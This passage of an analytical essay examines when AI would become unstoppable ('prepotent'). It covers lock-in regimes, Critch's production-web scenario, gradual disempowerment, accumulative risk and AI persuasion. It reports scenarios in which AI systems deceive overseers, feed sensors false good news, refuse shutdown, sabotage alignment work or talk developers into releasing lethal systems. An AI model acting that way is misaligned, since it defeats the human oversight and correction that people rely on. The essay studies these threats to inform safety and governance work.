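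*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought, 2023) examines whether a regime could last this long. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that AGI would make it feasible for an institution to pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but makes no claim about how likely this is. Such an institution would have to preserve its goals, keep its AI systems loyal to them, and defend itself.

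Preserving the goals is the easiest part. The institution could store them as digital minds able to judge new situations, and keep copies in many places. Computers can correct small errors by comparing copies and following the majority. If each copy of a piece of data independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%.

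The AI's loyalty is less certain. Error correction protects stored data, but an AI might still change its values because it had correctly learned something new. The institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and have fresh copies of the original decide difficult questions. If all this failed, it could ban philosophical inquiry or halt technological progress. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid. They concede they cannot rule out every source of drift, and their argument depends on people first learning how to align AGI.

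For defence, they assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, as the council does. It could then assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting eight advanced chips, which probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. One more decade at those rates would cut the annual cost to between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion. A regime with loyal AI soldiers would probably need much less surveillance.

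Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a world regime run by loyal AI could outlast past dictatorships such as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years, because it would have no foreign states to invade it and no human soldiers to rebel. They also discuss the deaths of leaders, but cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If so, most of the added stability would have to come from the AI's protection against coups and invasions rather than from a longer-lived ruler.

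Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that defence might become permanently easier than attack, particularly if people settled other star systems. This could make a concentration of power permanent. But it could equally protect rival powers from one another, so it would help the council only if the council had already defeated its rivals.

The members of the council might not die. Medicine might stop them from ageing, or computers might run detailed copies of their brains. As long as they stayed alive and could stop the AI, it would not be prepotent. If only the copies survived, the AI's prepotence would depend on whether a digital copy of a person counts as human. Critch and Krueger leave that question aside because they suspect it makes little difference to most current approaches to safety.

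Lock-in covers both possibilities. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the world becomes locked in when its previously uncertain long-term future becomes much more predictable. They chose not to define lock-in by whether anyone could change the feature, because they would then have to specify whose abilities count. An immortal council that could free everyone tomorrow, but almost certainly never will, has therefore locked in its rule even though its AI is not prepotent.

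## Third case: an economy of AI-run companies that nobody directs

Under the council, ten people could each order the machines to stop. Suppose instead that AI runs most of the world's companies, that these companies compete, and that nobody directs them all. Even if none of them plans to conquer anything, together they might transform the Earth in a way that people could not stop, which would make them prepotent as a group.

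### From automated companies to a machine economy

Critch and Krueger include economic displacement in their list of social conditions that make a catastrophe more likely. Many writers have warned that automation could cause mass unemployment. Critch and Krueger call that prospect bleak but not a threat to human survival in itself. It becomes one, they argue, if the trend goes far enough:

1. Idealistic people set up companies that run without human managers, hoping to make finance, supply chains or manufacturing more transparent or efficient.
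2. These autonomous companies outcompete human institutions and replace them.
3. Some of them move into mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply raw materials to autonomous companies in other industries.
4. Some combination of these companies becomes able to sustain and expand an economy without any people.

Humans can then no longer influence the companies by offering or withholding work, goods or money, because the companies need none of these from people. Critch and Krueger call this a loss of trade leverage and say it could make the machine economy as a whole prepotent. They trace the argument to Turing's 1951 lecture.

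The fourth step matters more than how many jobs people have lost. Suppose the machine companies make 99% of what they use and buy the rest from people, including a chemical they need to make computer chips. If the companies have no substitute, people can halt chip production by refusing to sell the chemical. On the other hand, half of all adults might still work in restaurants, schools and theatres, yet have no leverage over companies that never buy these services.

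But people with nothing to sell can still pass laws, cut power lines and send in troops, and a government can close a company without trading with it. So even if people lose their trade leverage, a machine economy is prepotent only if it could also withstand everything else they might do to it.

If it could, Critch and Krueger expect its resource use and waste to be dangerous by default, for the reasons in the human fragility argument. The leading companies would have to coordinate to provide, or at least allow, something like social assistance and environmental protection. They would also need some reason to do this other than the value of what people produce.

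### Why nobody would be responsible

Critch and Krueger classify the machine economy as uncoordinated development, in which no single team is primarily responsible for the dangerous technology. One firm might write the negotiating software, another design the mining robots, and a third automate the power stations. Each product could be safe when its makers tested it.

In Critch and Krueger's simplest example, Groups A and B separately release products that combine into a prepotent system. Some people in each group might foresee this and carry on, because their own group still gains by releasing its product. Nobody has tried to make the combination safe, so Critch and Krueger think it relatively likely to be unsurvivable. A single team that built the whole system could at least test it and decide not to release it. Neither group has the combined system to test, just as nobody can test an entire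 economy before it exists.

Critch and Krueger recommend careful assessments of what publicly available algorithms and hardware could do in combination. This would be a large task, because 1,000 technologies make 499,500 possible pairs and some dangerous combinations might need three or more technologies. For economic displacement, they recommend mechanisms to keep people, and AI systems aligned with people, economically relevant, but they do not say what these mechanisms would be.

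### Why one powerful AI would soon become many

ARCHES describes the relationship between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people hand over tasks and remain responsible for them. This avoids assuming that an AI has a point of view. Critch and Krueger distinguish four kinds of delegation, each named with the number of humans first. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Kind of delegation | Example |
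|---|---|
| Single/single | A shopkeeper has one AI do the accounts |
| Single/multi | A retailer uses separate AIs for buying, pricing and delivery |
| Multi/single | Several countries share one AI that manages a river |
| Multi/multi | Thousands of companies trade with each other through their own AIs |

An institution counts as a single human stakeholder if it is united enough for an AI to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open how to tell whether an institution is united enough.

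Most technical research on AI safety before 2020 concerned single/single delegation. Critch and Krueger argue in their multiplicity thesis that this situation would not last once the AI was powerful. More people would become involved as outsiders sought a share of control, or if the creators disagreed about how to use the system. The number of AI systems would also grow as the creators sold the system and others imitated it.

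It is less clear whether anyone needs to prepare for this. On the optimistic view, people who had powerful and obedient AI systems could coordinate their use through ordinary diplomacy and regulation. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, which countries signed in 1987 to ban the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. For the pessimistic view, they cite the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing traders' algorithms interacted and American share prices suddenly collapsed.

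Neither precedent is very close. The ozone treaty shows that countries can agree on a shared danger if they have more than a decade, but they might not have that long with AI. The flash crash shows that algorithms can together do something none of their owners intended, but prices recovered most of their losses the same afternoon. Critch and Krueger argue that it would be wise to study multi/multi delegation before the world becomes so unstable that people need the answers, but they do not predict which view is right.

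### The production web

ARCHES gives the machine economy only a few paragraphs. Critch describes it much more fully in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published online on 31 March 2021.

The story begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which study a firm's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can manage their staff directly. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it.

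Highly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities begin to trade with each other and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One of the firms adapts the management assistant software to do engineering, including improving itself. Within a few years, most firms in the web have replaced all their human workers with software and robots, and the workers leave with generous payments.

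People have little reason to object at first, because goods and services are plentiful and very cheap. Human-run banks are too slow for the firms, so they switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without transaction records to follow. Courts are little help either, because under competition law they judge companies largely by how well consumers are doing. Even the firms' own boards cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

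Each firm aims, roughly, to maximise production in its own industry. More precisely, its behaviour comes from a large, opaque network that its developers trained to produce good business results in the software's early years. By the time people become certain that the firms' aims are incompatible with human survival, they can no longer shut the facilities down. The firms, which no longer need to please anyone, gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

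Critch then changes the details of the story, but the ending is the same each time. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and the economies of those countries boom, so stricter countries have to relax their own rules or lose influence.

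### Processes that survive a change of participants

Critch calls this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. It is robust because it tends to continue when something disturbs one of the participants, and agent-agnostic because it matters little which participant does which step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives if different people lead at different times.

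In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch compares it to a control loop, which keeps correcting a system towards the same result, as a thermostat does with room temperature. If one firm keeps its human managers, it loses business to firms that do not, and the economy continues to automate. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explains the outcome more by the market's overall structure and the roles within it, such as producer and consumer, than by the choices of particular firms.

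One way to reduce the risk is to give every AI system strong preferences against marginalising or killing people. Another is to reduce competitive pressure and help firms cooperate. Critch thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary, but warns that fixing or closing one company may achieve little because another would take its place. Changing how all the companies behave may even be easier than changing one, just as it can be easier to persuade a whole group not to go to a restaurant than to persuade one member to stay behind.

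Putting people back into the process may not help if the structure stays the same. In another of Critch's stories, two countries use AI to watch for attacks, and each has threatened to annihilate the other if it detects one. A false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. The outcome is the same whether the system retaliates automatically or alerts human officers who have public instructions to retaliate.

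The weakest assumption in the production web is that competition quickly drives out inefficient companies. A reviewer who considered the post one of the most important ever written on the subject objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may rebel. A state monopoly or a family firm with loyal customers might keep its human managers for decades. Such exceptions could slow the process without stopping it, since the web needs only enough automated firms to supply one another.

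A process can also be robust without being unstoppable in the ARCHES sense. Critch's examples show that a process can survive the loss of any one participant, but a prepotent process would have to survive the opposition of every human being. The walk to the restaurant is hard for one person to prevent, but it ends at once if everybody decides to go home.

### A prepotent economy without a ruler

The production web is prepotent by the end of the story, because its industry transforms the planet and people cannot stop it. ARCHES defines an AI system broadly enough to count the whole web as one, even though its companies compete.

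No single firm needs to have a decisive strategic advantage. A mining company, for example, depends on other firms for electricity, robots and chips, and would probably lose a fight against all of them. Together the firms have more power than humanity, but they have no leadership that could decide to dominate anyone. If they set up a common government, it might become the kind of actor Bostrom had in mind, but the scenario doesn't require this.

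A faster version divides power even more clearly. Software organisations with no human managers spread through the world economy in about a year, winning public support with free houses and food. Three of them then begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. To avoid conflict, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, and each fortifies its own against the other two. People lose control of the Earth without any single organisation taking over.

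It is harder to say exactly when the web becomes prepotent, because the story gives two reasons why people cannot shut it down. The facilities are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. Defences could make a shutdown impossible, while dependence only makes it harmful, and the ARCHES test, read literally, ignores that harm. In the version with automated banks, governments decide against a shutdown because it would mean civil war with the companies and the people who rely on them. The ARCHES test assumes that those people would side with everyone else, so at that stage the web is prepotent only if a united humanity would still fail to shut it down.

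A government trying to detect such an economy in advance would therefore do better to find out how long mines, power stations and chip factories could keep running without human workers, and whether anyone could still turn them off. It would learn little from looking for the most powerful company.

### Whether companies and governments would prevent it

Critch considers extinction through the interactions of many AI systems much more likely than a takeover by a single system. In the discussion of the 2021 post, Critch put the chance of such a takeover this century at no more than about 3%, and gave at least a 10% chance to extinction through a race in which two or more cultures keep reducing their control over their technology.

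One of Critch's reasons is that companies have a commercial incentive to solve single/single alignment, since they want the AI systems they sell to do what customers ask, but preventing harm from many systems interacting may be nobody's job. Critch compared this to a patient receiving a huge medical bill because nobody completed an authorisation form. The patient or the doctor's office could have checked, but neither clearly had to.

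Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found this less persuasive because governments, regulators and national security agencies already try to manage problems that involve many parties, and would try especially hard with one that could kill everyone. Shah also thought that societies had mostly solved such problems through governance, without much need for technical research. American institutions had provided roads and electricity and avoided nuclear war, though Shah conceded that their record on climate change counted against this view.

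The disagreement was smaller than this might suggest. Shah gave about a 10% chance to an existential catastrophe caused by AI systems that do not try to do what their users want, assuming that people especially concerned about the long-term future did nothing to prevent it. Shah was inclined to give a similar chance to catastrophes from wider social and economic effects, including those Critch described, and saw no good reason to think them much more likely than a failure of alignment.

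Krueger, a co-author of ARCHES, disagreed with Critch and doubted that the incentives would lead companies to solve single/single alignment well enough or soon enough. Shah replied that the 10% estimate came from this. A company with strong incentives to make a safe product can still release an unsafe one, particularly if the fault takes years to appear or a competitor is about to release its own product.

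Krueger was also less confident than Shah that institutions could keep up. Critch and Krueger ask readers to imagine that, ten years from now, half of humanity can suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance very quickly, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power. Krueger put a more extreme version to Shah, in which everyone wakes up a million times smarter. Shah roughly agreed about what would follow, but said the case for optimism assumes no such sudden jump.

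Shah's answer is reasonable for a gradual transition. The doubling in the pace of AI progress that METR estimated at Anthropic in 2026 is far smaller than either imagined change. But a series of smaller accelerations can also leave institutions behind, if each one gives regulators less time than the last.

Critch has since become much more pessimistic. Critch's 2024 post, *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, gives a 44% chance that between 2030 and 2040 enough industries will be automated to sustain a non-human economy, leading to the death of humanity. The last people would die between 2040 and 2050. Critch now expects some powerful people to accept this outcome, so the process is no longer wholly unintended. Critch proposes preserving industries that specifically care for human beings, such as healthcare, so that powerful businesses have a commercial interest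 in keeping people alive.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training AI from human feedback, raised a different objection in the discussion of the 2021 post. The production web seemed to him to depend on ordinary failures of single/single alignment. If an AI served a company's shareholders, it would give them the proceeds when they asked and would not let them run out of air. The company could be fully automated, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as any of them while still serving its shareholders. So it was unclear to him why the firms would ever stop benefiting their owners.

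Critch replied by describing an AI chief executive that meets regularly with its board to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them in order to keep up with competitors, even though the AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement.

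Critch thinks alignment is a matter of degree and that small shortfalls can add up. He pointed out that 1 to the millionth power is still 1, whereas 0.9999 to the millionth power is almost zero. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what people value, and the losses multiplied, only about 37% would remain after 10,000 decisions. But if people checked after every 100 decisions and restored what had been lost, the figure would never fall below 99%. How much is preserved therefore depends on whether anyone can still make corrections.

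Christiano thought an AI that satisfied its board from day to day while drifting further from what the board really wanted was more than slightly misaligned. He considered it a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. In his view, an aligned AI might act quickly without asking permission, but it would still return the company's resources when the board asked for them. Another commenter suggested that the answer depended on how hard the checks would be. If a small team could do them in a few days, the AI might be nearly aligned to begin with, but if they took a significant share of the time and effort people had put into training the AI, the misalignment would be serious.

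They also disagreed about how much advantage firms would gain by ignoring human needs. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of income, while a more generous owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. Christiano estimated that the generous owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. The loss is smaller if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, because the generous owner would then keep 10,000<sup>(0.95/0.99) − 1</sup>, or about 69%, of the original share. An owner who reinvested only 50% would keep about 1% of the original share but still be about 100 times richer than at the start.

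This is a strong reply to the idea that generous owners would quickly disappear. But it depends on those owners keeping their property and on some of the Earth staying habitable, and it does not apply to people who owned only their labour. Christiano thought competition was more likely to do harm through insecure property rights or war than through differences in saving.

Critch also suggested that the parts of rival institutions that care only about production might cooperate with each other better than the institutions themselves do, and eventually overwhelm them. Christiano asked for an example and argued that competition should eliminate this kind of cooperation, since an American manufacturer that shared its methods freely with Chinese competitors would lose business to American firms that charged for theirs. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if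 both gained. That is plausible, but it does not explain why firms that bargain so well over prices would fail to protect their owners' survival.

Today's companies give Critch's side some support. Another commenter pointed out that a company can raise its share price by polluting the place where its shareholders live. The shareholders gain money but may still be worse off, so a company that maximised its share price perfectly would not necessarily act in their interests.

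A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which tells a similar story with a different explanation. AI runs factories, investments and weapons, and people increasingly judge it by results because they cannot follow what it does. Early systems commit fraud or hide bad news, so people penalise any deception they later discover and add more cameras and auditors. This works for a while, but eventually AI systems build and maintain the sensors too, and their training has taught them to ensure that no problem is ever reported. In the end, machines take over the sensors, feed them permanent good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

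Competition also matters in this story. For some time, people know they could shut down the new factories, but neither the United States nor China can do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. Shah observed, and Critch agreed, that both stories rely on a failure of coordination and a failure of alignment, and that fixing either failure would make both stories much less plausible. Christiano and Critch also ended closer to agreement than they began, since both accepted that people need to be good at alignment and at cooperating on it.

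Christiano's estimate of the stakes was lower than Critch's later one. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment research, he guessed that failing to align AI makes the future perhaps 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This figure measures the average loss of humanity's potential, so it is not directly comparable with a probability of extinction.

### If every AI obeyed its owner

The definition of prepotence helps settle part of this dispute. Suppose every company in the production web had a human owner and an AI that would stop at once if the owner told it to. If everyone on Earth agreed to end the transformation, the owners would give the order and the factories would close. The web would not be prepotent, however fierce the competition had been, unless the damage could continue without the factories.

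An economy therefore needs more than competition to be prepotent. Some of its AI systems might refuse to stop, as Christiano's objection suggests. Some companies might have no owner, like the software organisations in Critch's faster story, and nobody who could command them. Critch and Krueger note that a few existing systems without owners, such as the internet, are already difficult to shut down by legitimate means. Or the order to stop might come after the companies had set off an irreversible change in the atmosphere.

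Competition could still lead people into any of these situations. A board under pressure may cancel the checks that would have revealed a disobedient AI, and an entrepreneur may leave out a stop command because customers want a service that no government can shut down. Even if the AIs obeyed their owners, that would not be enough to save people if every owner waited for the others to stop first.

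## Fourth case: people could stop the AI and do not

An AI could lead to human extinction even if people were able to stop it for most or all of the time before then. They might not stop it because they depend on it, profit from it, disagree about the danger, or believe the AI when it says there is none. None of these reasons makes the AI prepotent, because the ARCHES definition covers only AI that people could not stop even if they all suddenly agreed to.

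### What the assumption of agreement leaves out

Suppose AI systems manage most of the world's farms and use a cheap pesticide that is slowly making people infertile. Farmers profit from it, some governments deny the evidence, and others refuse to give it up before their rivals do. People could still stop the harm by agreeing to go back to older pesticides. The farming systems are therefore not prepotent, although they may cause human extinction.

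If people could still save themselves at every point, the farming systems would be what Critch and Krueger call extinctive. But few disasters of this kind would remain preventable to the end. Once the pesticide had made everyone infertile, people could still replace it but not undo the damage. By waiting too long, they would have let the impact become unstoppable, which would make the farming systems prepotent even though their software had not changed. An AI stays extinctive without becoming prepotent only if people can save themselves until almost the last generation, as with the AI companions so absorbing that people stop having children.

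Real agreement is also much harder to reach than the definition assumes. If ten governments must all ban the pesticide, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so in time, the chance of a complete ban is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. The ARCHES test in effect sets each government's chance at 100%. But the decisions would not be independent, and a few early bans might lead the other governments to follow or to hold out for better terms.

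Critch and Krueger give several reasons why people might fail to act. They quote a 2007 paper by Matheny, who says that people struggle to estimate the chances of rare events, that politicians may not plan far beyond the current administration, and that nobody who pays to reduce the risk of extinction gets a noticeable private benefit. Public discussion could also deteriorate. Too many false alarms might make people stop listening, or opinions about AI might divide along party lines, as opinions about climate change have. Researchers might keep their findings secret for fear of misuse, and the association with science fiction might make the subject seem silly.

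### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose its influence without any AI seizing power. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version of it as *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Krueger, one of the six authors, also co-wrote ARCHES.

The argument starts with two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people. People have some direct control over these systems, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also need human workers, thinkers and officials to function, so they have to look after people to some extent. AI that replaces human labour and thought would weaken both kinds of influence, even if it improved gradually.

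AI would replace workers and then the people who make business decisions. It would also produce more and more of what people read and watch. Until now, a culture has had to keep its members alive and productive, because a movement that told its followers to starve would soon have nobody left to spread its ideas. Machines could keep spreading those ideas regardless of how many people were harmed.

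Governments would need citizens less if AI produced most of the taxable wealth and did the work of soldiers and officials. Politicians might still vote on laws, but they would rely on AI systems to recommend, draft and implement them.

Losing influence in one area could weaken people's influence in the others. People who lose their jobs to AI might normally vote to tax the companies that replaced them. But AI-generated media could convince them that the tax would hurt them, and their votes might achieve little if officials no longer needed public support. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* argues that researchers often accept the economic part of the argument but resist what it implies for states and culture, and that some would rather discuss details, such as whether machines will ever outcompete people at giving massages.

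These connections could also protect people. Citizens who kept their political power could vote themselves an income and spend it on media that served their interests. The argument therefore works only if there is reason to expect the harmful feedback to be stronger, and critics have focused on this point.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a critic, accepts that most people might lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI did all the work, income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. Governments could tax any wages that AI systems earned. For example, if AI systems received 80% of all income, a 50% tax on their income, paid out to people, would raise the human share from 20% to 60%.

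A few owners, executives and officials might keep most of the human share. But the critic sees no reason why the dozens of people who run the leading countries and AI companies would let competition disempower them too. If their AI systems were aligned, they could ask those systems for an honest forecast and then negotiate with one another. The critic guesses that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

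Kulveit replied in the comments that property rights and taxes depend on the state, so people without wages would rely on the state more than they do now. People might also have little say over money collected in their name. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king no longer decides how to spend the revenue. Kulveit also expects that institutions' AI systems will serve the institutions themselves rather than the people nominally in charge of those institutions.

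Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up their remaining powers after seeing what happened to those who resisted. This history supports Kulveit's claim that a title can outlast its power, but it is poor evidence that rulers can lose their power without noticing.

The definition of prepotence clarifies part of this dispute. If the critic is right and a few people remain in charge, they can stop the AI, so it is not prepotent, just as the ten-member council's AI is not. Even if Kulveit is right that no individual controls the institutions, everyone acting together might still control them. A unanimous humanity includes every legislator, judge and general, so it could pass any law or amend the constitution. AI systems loyal to an institution would be prepotent only if people could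 not stop them even with instructions that everyone supported and that followed proper procedure.

### Why would nobody fix the AI?

The critic also argues that gradual disempowerment depends on an unstable degree of alignment. The AI systems must be aligned well enough not to seize power but too poorly to protect people's interests. Companies could assign millions of these systems to alignment research, where they would work more than 100 times as fast as people for years. The systems would either solve the problem or sabotage the work, in which case the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

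However, the critic also describes a version in which people do not want the problem solved. About 20 leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of other firms adapt their models for customers. People prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. Many come to believe that AI deserves to inherit the world, partly because this justifies what they are already doing. Those who disagree use AI less and so lose influence. Eventually, people have to use AI systems that spend more than 99% of the resources they control on their own aims.

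The critic found this story more convincing than expected, but still thought a change on that scale unlikely. This version is the most relevant to the definition of prepotence, because people could stop the process at almost any time but do not want to.

The same notes suggest leaving most work on gradual disempowerment until later, since people will understand the problem better as it develops and will have AI to help them. This is reasonable if people notice the problem while they can still act, but they may lose influence as they become aware of it. A general strike is a powerful threat only while companies need workers, so workers who wait for conclusive evidence may find that striking no longer works.

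The critic also questions whether giving up control would be bad. If AI were well aligned and much more competent than people, leaving important decisions to people might be like leaving them to a ten-year-old. But people who are wrong about the AI's alignment can correct the mistake only if they can still take the decisions back.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways an existential catastrophe could happen. On the decisive hypothesis, a sudden, large-scale event leads to extinction or permanently reduces humanity's potential. The standard example is a superintelligence told to make paperclips, which eliminates people so that they cannot switch it off. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

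Researchers usually study the smaller harms, such as disinformation, surveillance and job losses, as social or ethical problems, separately from existential risk. Kasirzadeh argues that these harms could interact. For example, people who no longer trust their government might ignore its warnings about a cyberattack, and the damage might then cause already struggling banks to fail.

The distinction is about how a catastrophe develops, while prepotence is about whether people could stop it. In an accumulative catastrophe, every AI system involved might be easy to switch off for decades, and prepotence might begin only with the final collapse. If a drought or an earthquake triggered that collapse, it would still be unclear whether AI had caused the transformation or only left society unable to cope.

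In gradual disempowerment, people could lose all influence over factories, hospitals and courts even while these worked better than ever. A government that looked only for signs of breakdown would miss this loss of influence.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In both, society moves towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas real people protest, organise and change their minds about new technology. Jedlička argues that an invention can make new actions possible, but people decide whether to take them.

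In a simple model, a society can at first withstand a shock of size 100. Each year, harm from AI reduces this figure by five points and repairs restore three. After 30 years, the society can withstand a shock of size 40. If the early harm alarmed people enough to raise repairs to five points a year, the society's resilience would stop falling. The accumulative hypothesis therefore depends both on the harms and on people responding to them too weakly or too late.

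Jedlička does not estimate how strong the response would be, and uses historical comparisons mainly to illustrate possible mechanisms. People who resisted new technology in the past usually had some leverage, because factories and armies needed them. Resistance would not necessarily make the world safer, either. Jedlička thinks the most consequential disruptions may come before the AI exists, from conflict over AI that people expect to arrive soon.

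### Social acumen

Critch and Krueger think an AI could also become prepotent through social acumen, the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources. They compare this to the Holocaust, which they attribute largely to the influence of one person's words at a time of political unrest.

Whether persuasion makes an AI prepotent depends on what people do after it persuades them. Suppose an AI convinces everyone that it is harmless, but engineers keep its off switches. The ARCHES test sets aside the effect of the persuasion, so the AI is not prepotent. If the AI instead convinces people to dismantle the switches and put it in charge of the power stations and the weapons that guard them, people may be unable to stop it even if they later change their minds. In that case, the AI would be prepotent if its impact were large enough.

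Hitler's rise to power involved both kinds of persuasion, along with a great deal of violence. Speeches and propaganda won support, and in March 1933 the German parliament, under heavy intimidation, gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliament's consent. After that, Germans who changed their minds had no lawful way to stop him, but other countries were still able to defeat Germany. To become prepotent in this way, an AI would have to control enough resources that even the countries it had not persuaded could not stop it.

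The definition does not specify how long the sudden agreement lasts. Suppose it would take six months to shut an AI down, and the AI could talk half of the engineers out of it within a week. The AI is unstoppable if the agreement only has to exist at the start, but not if people are assumed to keep agreeing until they finish. The first reading seems closer to the purpose of the concept, since people who cannot keep to a decision long enough to carry it out have lost control in any ordinary sense.

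It is uncertain how much AI would influence public opinion. Kulveit argues that whoever produces most of a culture shapes what its consumers want, and does not need wealth to do so. Anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money already influence political discussion in the United States. The critic replied that people would own the AI systems that produced culture, and so would still control what shaped their preferences.

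A commenter on the same notes doubted that the side with the most AI would win the argument. French aristocrats read Voltaire, even though he attacked their privileges, because few of their defenders were as witty. AI could make witty writing easy to produce. Even if groups that favoured human control ran only 1% of the AI systems producing content, their material might be as engaging as everyone else's, and people might prefer its message. This assumes that people would see the material, which would depend on who ran the platforms.

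An AI might need to persuade only a few people with access to the right computers, rather than the public. Critch and Krueger mention that an AI system could produce a morally confusing argument that convinces its own developers to release something lethal.

### When the process would become prepotent

Most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without any AI becoming prepotent. People could lose their wages, their cultural influence and the attention of their governments, and still be able to shut down every AI system if they all agreed. If they had also forgotten how to grow food without AI, a shutdown would be deadly, but they could still carry it out.

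The process would become prepotent if the damage became irreversible, as in the pesticide example, or if people gave up the physical means of stopping it. They might give up those means in many small steps. For example, one country might automate the guards at its data centres, another might let AI manage its electricity grid, and a third might close the last factory that makes equipment people can operate by hand. Each step might be easy to reverse, even if by the end people could no longer reverse them all.

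It would be hard to tell when people had reached that point. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence over the economy, culture and the state, but nobody knows where the tipping points are. Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and never again having a realistic way to regain it. Their scale runs from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong influence. A low score shows that people have little influence now, but not that they could never regain it.

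Some warning signs might appear in ordinary work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks at how people lose influence in their everyday use of AI assistants, and connects this to the society-wide process. Workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If such teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people care about while people still take part in it. Researchers could look for this drift today, but they could not learn from it whether humanity could still stop the systems.

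Shutdown drills would be a more direct test. A country could disconnect the AI that runs one region's electricity grid for a week and have engineers operate it by hand. If they failed, the country would know it was losing the ability to manage without AI. Success would be less informative, for the same reason the council could learn little by ordering its AI to pause for an hour. As people came to depend more on AI, drills would become more necessary but also more expensive, so officials would be more tempted to cancel them.

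Failing to notice that people can no longer stop an AI could itself be dangerous. Critch and Krueger point out that developers who do not realise a system is prepotent will have based their safety work on false assumptions. If the change is gradual, a whole society could make the same mistake, with safety plans that all assume someone can step in later.

### Two readings of "unstoppable"

"Unstoppable" could mean that people could not stop an AI even if they all agreed to, as in ARCHES, or that existing institutions could not realistically stop it. The table applies both readings to an AI whose impact is large enough to meet the definition's first condition.

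| Situation | Unstoppable even with unanimous agreement? | Unstoppable to existing institutions? |
|---|---|---|
| Most people like the AI, and governments could shut it down if voters asked | No | No |
| Most people want to stop the AI, but rival governments cannot agree to | No | Yes |
| Stopping the AI would cut off food to billions of people | No, on a literal reading | Probably |
| People have handed the AI everything they would need to stop it | Yes | Yes |

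The institutional reading includes failures of coordination, which are a large part of gradual disempowerment. But it does not cover the case in the first row, where institutions work properly and carry out the wishes of people who have made a terrible mistake. No test of humanity's ability to stop the AI can detect that danger, because it comes from what people want.

An advantage of the unanimity reading is that current politics does not affect whether an AI counts as unstoppable. Under the institutional reading, an AI might be unstoppable before an election and stoppable the next day. Many familiar technologies would also count as unstoppable. Humanity could stop burning coal, for example, but governments have tried for decades to agree on how to do it. If "unstoppable" covered everything that people have failed to stop, it would no longer distinguish the special danger of a technology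 that nobody can ever switch off.

For a government deciding when to act, though, the institutional reading is more useful. Acting once the AI is prepotent would be too late, so the government needs to know how much agreement a shutdown would require, how long it would take, and whether enough of the necessary people would cooperate.

Telling the public that institutions cannot stop an AI carries some risk. Jedlička cites the example of a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. People who believed that no government could stop AI might likewise give up campaigning for treaties and paying for emergency shutdown systems, which could make their belief true even if it was false at first.

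## Fifth case: a released system copies itself faster than people can respond

An AI might also be unstoppable simply because it spreads too fast, even if everyone recognises the danger and tries to remove it. Critch and Krueger use this possibility to show that prepotence does not require general intelligence.

### The comparison with a virus

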